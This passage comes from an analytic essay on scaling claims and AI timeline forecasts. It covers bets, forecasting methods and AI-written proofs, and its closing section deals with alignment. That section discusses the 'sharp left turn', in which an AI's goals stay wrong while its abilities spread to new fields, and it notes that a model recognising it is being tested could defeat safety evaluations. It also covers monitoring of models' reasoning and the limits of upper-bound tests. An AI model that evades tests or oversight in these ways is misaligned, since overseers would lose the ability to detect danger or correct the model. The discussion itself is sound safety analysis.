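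Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is a much better test. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. According to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in early 2025. When Marcus reviewed 2025, he thought AI had managed at most four of the tasks and possibly none.

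Advocates of scaling have been wrong mainly about when very broad abilities would arrive. Elon Musk's prediction of general intelligence by the end of 2025 failed. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spelled out what would count and gave the prediction about a 6% chance. By early December 2026, AI had reached that level in parts of mathematics, but METR's tests of judgement don't suggest that it has done so in most disciplines. If nothing changes by spring 2027, the prediction will have failed. That would refute versions of the ability and sufficiency claims that set this date, but not versions that set a later one.

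People who forecast specific measurements have guessed both too high and too low. Ajeya Cotra registered predictions for 2025 and scored them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had expected benchmark scores to be somewhat higher than they were, and AI companies' revenue to be much lower. In February 2026 she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January already felt "much too conservative". The magazine The Argument also reviewed predictions for 2025, and found that those that mostly expressed a liking or dislike for AI had done badly.

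This evidence seems to count against confident claims that a particular task is beyond language models, and against early predicted dates for general intelligence. But it is a poor sample, because people remember the most dramatic predictions and most forecasters never publish a full list of theirs.

### A bet on eight hours

In 2025, Cole Wyeth, whose view of computability theory came up earlier, expected METR's time horizon to stall between 4 and 16 hours. He thought longer tasks would require a model to build its own understanding of a problem, which language models couldn't do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects rapid progress, asked him for a disagreement they could settle before 2027. They bet on whether the horizon would reach eight hours by 2027.

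Before the result, Kokotajlo said that if the trend faltered, he would expect advanced AI to arrive significantly later, and Wyeth said that if it continued, he would become very worried that general intelligence was near.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR's first estimate of its horizon was 14.5 hours, according to a comment on Manifold. Wyeth conceded the bet. He had expected for a couple of months to lose, but the score still surprised him, and he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not. METR's later estimate had a wide margin of error that didn't rule out a horizon below eight hours, but the bet was about METR's best estimate.

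This is close to how Popper thought people should treat their theories. It worked because the two agreed on a number, a deadline and who would do the measuring. But it tested a trend in only one kind of ability, and its terms included neither loss nor scale. Another sceptic in the same discussion said he could easily imagine the trend reaching eight hours. He expected models to do much worse in an engineer's actual job than on METR's tasks, so the result that refuted Wyeth's view did not refute his.

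METR (2026) gives some support to that kind of doubt. It reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On another set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should roughly reflect how long it takes, didn't predict whether a model could do it. A claim about eight-hour tasks therefore has to specify the kind of task.

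### Ruthenis's forecast and what he did with it

Ruthenis published his forecast on 5 March 2025. He accepted that the scaling laws would hold but thought that they measured the wrong thing. He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that the pattern would continue through GPT-6. He also expected that reinforcement learning wouldn't generalise much beyond tasks that are easy to check, and that reports of AI systems making discoveries on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. In the 2030s, he predicted, language models would be no more than useful tools until somebody invented a different approach.

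Part of this has held up well. By March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* was estimating that models could often do software tasks that would take a person a month or more, if the result was easy to check. Claude had written a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, almost entirely on its own. On METR's ordinary tasks, *My picture of the present in AI* put the best public models at a little over an hour at an 80% success rate. The two estimates use different success rates, but that can't explain most of the gap, so ease of checking probably does matter about as much as Ruthenis said.

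Other parts were hard to refute by design. He predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps", so a large jump in a benchmark couldn't count against him. When a reader asked what would change his mind, his list included abilities so advanced that another reader complained they already amounted to general intelligence. A third thought the list was reasonable but concluded that people might have no warning until the last moment. A test is much less useful if a claim can fail it only when it is too late to act.

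He did name one exception, writing that if AI solved mathematics, it "might invalidate the rest of my predictions", but he expected that it wouldn't.

In a 2026 post, written after AI had produced a major result on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, Ruthenis revised his view and said he expected AI to become superhuman at hacking, at the current style of AI research, and at "workmanlike" mathematics. He still doubted that the current approach could produce an intelligence that surpasses humanity at everything. He argued that the mathematical results so far were "conceptually stale", laborious constructions from known pieces, and he thought it significant that models had produced such a big result before producing even a small new concept.

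Lakatos would ask whether the idea of conceptual novelty leads to new predictions. Ruthenis introduced this distinction after the results arrived, and he conceded that it probably isn't quite the right one. He also wrote that there had been almost no new evidence since 2022 that current methods could go all the way. That is hard to accept, because he had listed success in mathematics as the thing most likely to overturn his forecast. Even if mathematics isn't solved, AI came much closer than he had expected, so his belief should have moved at least somewhat.

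Readers of the post suggested ways to make the idea testable. One proposed judging a proof's novelty by how long experts take to understand it. When a great mathematician does new work, even experts spend weeks learning to think in its terms, whereas specialists could follow the AI proofs almost immediately. Another proposed removing everything about general relativity from a model's training data, giving the trained model one textbook on the subject, and then setting it research problems suitable for a good graduate student. He predicted that a language model would be no help with the hard part, which is finding the right way to set up a problem. The experiment would be expensive, but a clear success by the model would refute his prediction.

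### Proofs and paid work

The mathematical results of late 2026 are stronger evidence than exam scores, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, open since the late 1970s, is the conjecture that computing the permanent of a matrix takes vastly more additions and multiplications than computing its determinant, although the two look almost the same. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. In early December, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match a four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

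For the ability claim, these proofs are strong evidence that models gained an ability that earlier models lacked. They are weaker evidence that lower loss caused it, because the companies had also changed their training methods. For the sufficiency claim, one proof establishes that some recipe at some affordable scale can prove a major open conjecture, and later failures can't undo that. It settles only this item on the list $T$. It also refutes sceptics who held that such systems can only reassemble answers that people have already found.

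Ruthenis's description fits the Poincaré result, which is a construction, better than it fits VP ≠ VNP. To prove that no short calculation exists, a model has to rule out every possible one, so a clever example isn't enough. The proof may still use only known ideas, so it doesn't refute Ruthenis.

The proofs also somewhat support the priority claim, since they came from companies that train general models and not from a program that experts had built for algebraic complexity. They provide no evidence about attribution, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement came from compute.

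Proofs are the extreme case of easily checked work, so ordinary paid work is a useful comparison. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often people judged the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

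This comes close to a bounded version of the sufficiency claim, with a fixed kind of task and an agreed pass mark. It is strong evidence against the idea that recent gains are confined to work that a program can check. It doesn't establish sufficiency, since the best model still fell short on 59% of the projects. But 100% may be the wrong standard for human level, because judges would presumably find that a competent professional matched or beat another of equal skill only a little more than half the time. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is too large to come only from differences in how strictly people judged, but it doesn't show how much came from scale.

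### Tests for the five claims

Each test below requires someone to fix the terms before seeing the result.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Can anyone run the test now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss claim | The losses of several much larger models fall within margins that developers published beforehand. | A larger model's loss is well above the whole range of forecasts, and several teams rule out bad settings, software errors and poor data. | Yes, but only developers can do it at the largest scales. Outsiders need their forecasts and compute figures. |
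| Ability claim | Abilities named in advance appear at the stated loss, in models from more than one recipe. | Loss falls to the stated level and the named abilities are missing, even after skilled people try to bring them out. | Yes, once a developer publishes the list and the loss. |
| Sufficiency claim | One model within the stated recipe and scale does every task in the set. | The best models at the stated limit still fail. Without a limit, nothing would refute it. | Partly. A success could come at any time, but a refutation has to wait until someone reaches the limit. |
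| Priority claim | General methods overtake expert-built ones in most of a set of fields chosen beforehand. | Expert-built methods keep their lead in many of those fields until the deadline, although compute has grown greatly. | Yes, but it would take years. Past cases are weaker evidence because people chose them afterwards. |
| Attribution claim | Old recipes with new amounts of compute recover most of the progress. | New recipes with old amounts of compute recover most of it. | Yes for small models. Only leading companies could do it at full size, and large joint gains might leave no single answer. |

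## What follows for forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

Nobody has confirmed or refuted the sufficiency claim, so anyone who forecasts the arrival of advanced AI has to give it a probability, at least implicitly. The arrival date depends on when developers have enough effective compute and, if the claim is false, also on when somebody finds the missing idea.

### A forecast as a weighted sum

Let $p$ be the probability that the sufficiency claim is true. The chance that advanced AI arrives by year $t$ is then

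$$P(T \le t) = p\,F_C(t) + (1-p)\,F_I(t)$$

$F_C(t)$ is the chance, if the claim is true, that developers have enough effective compute by year $t$. $F_I(t)$ is the chance, if the claim is false, that somebody has found the missing idea and put it to use by then.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster puts $F_C$ at 60% for the end of 2030, 90% for 2036 and 95% for 2046. Suppose also that a missing idea has a 5% chance of arriving in each year. Then $F_I$ after $n$ years is $1 - 0.95^n$, or 19%, 40% and 64% for the same three dates. (All these numbers are invented.)

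| Probability of the sufficiency claim | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 52% | 80% | 89% |
| 50% | 39% | 65% | 80% |
| 20% | 27% | 50% | 70% |

The median date moves from about 2030 to about 2036 as $p$ falls from 80% to 20%, with the same assumptions about compute and ideas in every row. Two people who share those assumptions can therefore have median forecasts about six years apart because they disagree about $p$.

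### Biological anchors

The oldest quantitative forecasts concentrate on $F_C$. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg with pioneering this method. They used the human brain to estimate how much compute general intelligence needs, and predicted that general intelligence would arrive when people had that much.

Ajeya Cotra built the most detailed version in 2020. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, using several biological comparisons as anchors. The lowest estimate multiplied the roughly 10¹⁵ operations a brain performs each second by the roughly 10⁹ seconds (some 30 years) a person takes to grow up and learn a profession, which gives about 10²⁴ operations. The highest counted the computation done by every nervous system in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations.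 She gave most weight to estimates in between, which were for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and spending would grow, and got a median arrival date of about 2050.

In 2023, GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the lowest anchor without becoming transformative, so that anchor was too low. But the main error made the forecast too late. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reassessed Cotra's model in 2026 and concluded that it greatly underestimated algorithmic progress but was more or less right about nearly everything else. Cotra had only one study to work from, which found that the compute required for image recognition fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 15 months. She cautiously assumed a halving every two to three years.

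If the required compute halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of 16 over ten years, compared with about 33,000 if it halves every eight months, as the later estimate for language models has it. An error of that size equals the effect of decades of falling chip prices.

One reader suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast, and that with a better estimate of algorithmic progress she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she'd had little freedom in choosing this parameter, and that even rounding the study's figure up would have given a date far too late. The reader answered that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply that algorithms were improving faster. Alexander seems right about the parameter, but the reader is right that a forecaster can adjust a model with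 this many inputs to reach a comfortable answer.

### Extending the time horizon

A newer method extends METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the horizon is now $h$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches $H$ after

$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h}\right) \text{ months}$$

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. That horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, and 7.4 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

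| Assumption about doublings | Horizon of a month | Horizon of a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes seven months, METR's original estimate for 2019 onwards | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| Each takes four months, close to its estimate since 2023 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| The first takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last | March 2027 | November 2027 |

The dates for a one-year horizon are two and a half years apart. The last row is an example of superexponential growth, and taken literally it makes the horizon infinite in June 2029, because the doubling times add up to only 40 months. A curve that flattens might never reach a one-month horizon.

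People also disagree about the target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI will become an "Automated Coder", meaning that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They say it is unclear what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Increasing the horizon by the same factor may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have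 grown exponentially. But if difficulty barely rises over one range of task lengths, it may also level off or rise steeply among longer tasks, and the formula above doesn't account for either possibility.

### Extrapolating from one model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The top score on the company's own version of the capabilities index rose by about 8 points, which would have taken around six months on the earlier trend. The estimated speed-up depends on which model the new trend line starts from. The rate of progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the line starts at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6.

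An analysis posted soon afterwards took a figure between the two, a threefold speed-up, and assumed that the time horizon would now double every month instead of every three. It converted the jump in the index into a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. Seven more doublings by the end of the year gave

$$87 \times 2^7 = 11{,}136 \text{ hours}$$

or more than five years of full-time work. With the old doubling time, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have grown to only about 150 by then. So a judgement about one model changed the forecast for the same year about seventyfold.

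The analyst warned that all the numbers were extremely uncertain and thought that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. The analyst still gave roughly even odds that AI could take over all AI research by the end of 2027. That forecast may turn out to be right, but one jump was very weak evidence for it.

### Calling the bend too early

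Forecasters can also be too quick to see a slowdown. People often answer a steep AI trend by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start out looking exponential and then flatten. Airspeed records followed such a curve, as new kinds of engine kept raising the record until it stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, accepts this but argues that people usually expect trends to level off sooner than they do. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that growth in solar power was about to stop, but it continued.

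Alexander's main example is a Wharton School paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

The sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the sigmoid had an extra parameter and they minimised its error in minutes, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Minimising error in minutes also means that a few recent models dominate the fit, since missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% is an error of 16 minutes, four times GPT-4's entire horizon.

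A sigmoid well below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential. At 5% of the ceiling the two differ by only about 5%, while METR's estimates for a single model can easily be off by a factor of two. A ceiling fitted to such early data therefore depends mostly on noise in the last few points.

A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, so the Wharton curve's ceiling is twice its value there. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the curve passed close to that, its ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four days before the date on the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR revised its tasks between the two releases, but that can't explain so large a gap.

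Ge and colleagues also had a second model, which Alexander leaves out of his joke about them. It multiplies one sigmoid for basic ability by another for reasoning. It closely followed METR's exponential until July 2026 and flattened only after that, so Opus 4.6 didn't refute it. But Newsroom America reports that METR found in its November update that some abilities were still improving exponentially, which counts against the model.

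Ge and colleagues' theory may hold up longer than either curve. They prove that a product of several sigmoids, each starting later than the last, keeps rising steeply until the final one levels off. If AI progress works like this, a forecast that the trend will continue is partly a forecast of new breakthroughs. It was reasonable for them to present a plateau as a plausible alternative, even though their dates were wrong.

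### Lindy's law

When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that an observer has probably not arrived at a special moment. Suppose a trend has lasted $T$ years, and the observer is equally likely to have arrived at any fraction of its total life. It will last at least $t$ more years if the fraction already gone is no more than $T/(T+t)$, so

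$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

Alexander dates the scaling era from 2019, which makes $T$ seven years. The chance that it lasts at least two more is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, as he says. The median is another seven years. (He also calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite.)

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the start date. If the trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the chance of its ending within two years was 55% when he wrote. If it began in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet contest, the chance was about 13%. The law doesn't determine which trend to count. People also write about AI progress because it is fast now, so they aren't looking at the trend at a random moment.

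A forecaster who knows what is driving a trend can easily beat Lindy's law. By 2008 Spain's economy had been growing for about 15 years, so Lindy's law gave only a 6% chance that the growth would end within a year. It did end, and the economy took until about 2017 to regain its former size. Someone who knew how much of the growth came from a construction boom could have made a better forecast. Alexander agrees that a causal model is preferable and recommends Lindy's law only for people who have none. But everyone forecasting AI knows something about the causes, because spending on compute is a known driver of progress and someone has to fund it.

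It is also unclear which trend has to continue. Loss, the capabilities index and the time horizon all measure "AI progress", but they haven't sped up or slowed down together, so one trend can end while another continues.

Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level. That is fair to someone who is sure of it, but less fair to someone who only doubts that the trend will continue, because doubt needs less support than a confident claim in either direction.

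### If AI needs a new idea

In a second essay that month, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that language models can never become generally intelligent, and asks how long the missing idea might take to arrive. He dates the transformer to nine years ago and modern deep learning to sixteen. By Lindy's law, those are also the median waits for another idea as big as each. The same rule gives a 25% chance that the wait is less than a third as long, which is about three years for an idea as big as the transformer and five for one as big as deep learning.

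This is an estimate of $F_I$ in the weighted sum. Over four years, the formula gives 31% for an idea the size of the transformer and 20% for one the size of deep learning, which is close to the invented 19% used earlier. So rejecting the sufficiency claim lowers the chance of advanced AI by 2030 but doesn't make it negligible. This seems to be Alexander's best point.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. Lindy's law uses only the time since the last breakthrough and ignores earlier gaps. On Alexander's list of landmarks, 43 years separate the multi-layer network of 1967 from modern deep learning in 2010. He answers the worry that the easy ideas are gone by noting that the number of researchers has grown enormously. He also expects a new idea to spread quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling up, and companies now have the computers.

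He goes further and suggests that if scaling stops producing progress, companies will try existing proposals and resume progress within months. That assumes one of the proposals works. Such a quick recovery is plausible if it takes an improvement like the reasoning models, but much less so if it takes an idea nobody has had yet.

### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, argues that the missing ideas are likely to be numerous and hard. He was debating Abram Demski, another researcher on AI risk, who at the time gave about a 60% chance of general AI by 2030. Benson-Tilsen's case has five steps:

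1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. There isn't strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them.
4. People should therefore be fairly uncertain about when AI will have them.
5. Uncertainty of this kind means spreading the probability over a long period.

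He supported the third step by pointing out that language models did badly on truly novel tasks, needed far more data than people do, and couldn't do much that a person with the same knowledge could. When a model did something impressive, he thought people should conclude, in part, that the task needed less general intelligence than they had believed. He also doubted that models could learn to make discoveries from text, because mathematicians publish their results and leave out most of the false starts. He asked "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" of anyone who expects models to become creative because they keep mastering new tasks.

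Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level, since each model wrote like a student a few years older than the last. He dropped this version of the argument when Benson-Tilsen pointed out that people had written the training data, so progress could well stall within the human range.

His better argument is that developers have changed their methods twice to get past such limits. A model that only imitates text can't reliably do better than the people who wrote the text. Training on people's preferences raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on automatically checked answers raises it again. Developers might make a third change. He also noted that small models had matched GPT-2 using about as much text as a child encounters, with some changes to their design and repeated training on the same text. Benson-Tilsen replied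 that GPT-2's performance is still much worse than a child's.

A participant in their discussion compared this to whack-a-mole, because Demski could answer each weakness but should expect others that nobody had named. Demski replied that AI developers can try again whenever they miss. This is a good answer to a long list of small obstacles, but it helps less with one obstacle that needs a deep idea, because unlimited attempts don't guarantee that anyone finds the idea soon.

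Demski's last argument was that AI might not need to be very creative. If it took over the routine parts of research, people would have more time for new ideas. Benson-Tilsen thought this was unlikely to do much more than double the speed of the relevant research. He gave the companies' current work less than a 4% chance of producing general AI by 2030.

That figure implies far more confidence than "fairly uncertain" does. In 2025, Lindy's law gave a 25% chance of another idea as big as deep learning within five years. But Benson-Tilsen thinks AI needs *several* ideas. If each independently has a 25% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all of them is about 6% for two ideas and under 2% for three. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many ideas are missing and whether finding one makes the next easier to find.

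Events since then have weakened the third step. Demski conceded in 2025 that models couldn't reliably prove new theorems, but by late 2026 they had settled major open problems. METR found that no AI-designed evaluation was clearly useful to its staff, which still fits Benson-Tilsen's view, though designing evaluations is a narrow test of creativity.

Benson-Tilsen also asked why Demski's forecast gave such a high chance for the next five years and a much lower one for each year after. Demski answered that spending on compute can't keep growing at its current rate beyond about 2030, and that a failure by then would itself be evidence against today's methods. The weighted sum shows how this works. Start with $p$ at 50% and the invented numbers above, and suppose 2030 ends without advanced AI. Then

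$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.81} \approx 0.33$$

A forecaster who started out giving the sufficiency claim a 50% chance should then lower that to 33%. A forecast can therefore reasonably peak in the next few years and have a long tail after that.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project are best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They now combine several methods because they distrust the time horizon as a sole guide. One is based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which they call uplift. An uplift of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast as they would without AI. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of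 an Automated Coder at 20:

$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. The estimate of present uplift matters a great deal. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029.

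Their overall forecasts for an Automated Coder that month, assuming that companies went as fast as they could, differed mainly in the late dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That rate is close to the slower of the two trend lines people had drawn through Mythos Preview. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

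Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published five days after METR's report. If nobody deliberately slows down, they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

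They estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures with such a speed-up by then, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

When a result is so unlikely under a model, there is reason both to doubt the model and to check the result. Filtering the model's simulations doesn't remove the doubt about the model. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,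 and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the true figure is near 1.1, most of the reason for the November revision disappears.

Their record is still better than that of many people who expected slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

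The forecast also depends on what companies and governments choose to do. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

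Faster research brings both parts of the weighted sum forward if AI can help find a missing idea as well as make known methods more efficient. METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, so its result is better evidence about known methods than about finding a missing idea. Benson-Tilsen had already asked, "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?", objecting that the companies aren't working on the ideas general intelligence needs.

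## How far alignment plans can rely on extrapolation

Benson-Tilsen's question applies to safety work too. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, and most people who work on it study today's language models. If advanced AI comes from a different idea, part of that work will be about the wrong systems. Alignment plans also assume that developers can foresee dangerous abilities, that a limit on compute or loss will limit the danger, and that alignment will keep pace as models improve. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

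### Today's systems as a guide to later ones

In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano used "prosaic" to describe advanced AI that people build with known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He argued that anyone who finds this plausible has no reason to put off alignment research, because the problem is nearly as easy to work on now as it will be once such systems exist. Researchers now call alignment research aimed at such systems prosaic alignment.

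The sufficiency claim predicts prosaic AI, but Christiano's argument for working on aligning it requires only a reasonable chance that the claim is true. If AI turns out to need new ideas, researchers will have wasted some of their effort, but otherwise they will have had years of practice on the right kind of system.

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known objection in 2022. He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would start to carry over to many fields it was never trained in, but that its alignment would not. He called this the "sharp left turn". He reasoned that an AI with mistaken ideas about physics will fail at engineering until it fixes them, whereas an AI with the wrong goal can succeed at everything it tries without ever correcting that goal. He compared this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving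 descendants. Human intelligence kept working in conditions that no ancestor had met, but people's goals diverged from leaving descendants, as their use of contraception shows.

This objection is compatible with the sufficiency claim. The same recipe at a larger scale could produce a system that behaves very differently from its predecessors, so even someone certain that scaling will work can't assume today's safety results will hold.

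Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind split the argument into three claims: abilities will generalise to many areas, alignment methods that used to work will fail as this happens, and people won't be able to intervene. They treated a sudden jump as optional, which makes the argument harder to dismiss by pointing to smooth curves, since the methods could also fail during a gradual change.

Quintin Pope criticized the analogy in 2023. He argued that evolution changed only genes, while people learned far faster within their own lifetimes, and that human abilities rose sharply once culture let them pass that learning on. Developers adjust a network's knowledge directly, so Pope saw no similar untapped source of faster learning. Steven Byrnes replied in 2025 that the worry is about systems that keep learning from their own discoveries, which could take them far from anything in their training.

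Pope seems right that human evolution is poor evidence about neural networks, but Byrnes's version of the argument doesn't need that analogy. Alignment methods haven't obviously collapsed as models have gone from school arithmetic to open problems in mathematics, but these models mostly stop learning when training ends, so the record so far hardly tests Byrnes's version. A test result probably carries over well to the next model unless that model can do something that defeats the test, the clearest example being recognizing that it is being tested.

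### Seeing dangerous abilities in time

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. According to a 2025 technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy biological weapons. They then test whether a model has these abilities. In one kind of test, novices carry out a simulation of the crucial steps, some with the model and some without it, and the developers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

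This kind of framework depends on a narrow form of the ability claim. Developers have to think of the dangerous abilities and notice them early enough, but they don't have to predict everything that a lower loss will bring.

How early developers need to start on a safeguard depends on how fast the relevant ability is growing. Suppose the safeguard takes six months to build and the ability doubles every four months. The ability will grow by a factor of $2^{6/4}$, or about 2.8, in that time, so the developers should start when a model is at about a third of the dangerous level. If the doubling time then falls to two months, the ability will grow eightfold in six months, and a model at a third of the dangerous level will reach that level in about three months, before the safeguard is ready. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026, so a change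 of pace this large is plausible.

The tests are also becoming less useful as models pass more of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by citing upper bounds on the risk it poses. Developers get such a bound when a model fails a well-run test, but they get only a lower bound when it passes, because it might have passed something much harder. The post suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved. That would keep the tests hard, but a model's failure to prove a theorem is very weak evidence about whether it can help somebody make a weapon.

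Developers also can't test for an ability they haven't thought of. Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of about 0.7, but he writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

OpenAI has partly moved from forecasting to checking each finished model. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026), describes a mandatory alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before wider use inside the company, along with monitoring of everything the model does. Lehane writes that safeguards must "stay ahead of capabilities" and that OpenAI will slow down or stop where it can't provide them. Checking the finished model is safer than forecasting because it doesn't assume that any trend continues. But the check comes only after the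 company has built the model, and the company has to run the model to do it.

### Limits on loss

If nobody can predict which abilities are coming, developers could agree to limit the quantity that seems to produce them. Pachocki proposed this in November 2026 when he published OpenAI's loss curve. Developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would commit not to cross each one until they had reached a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example was a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

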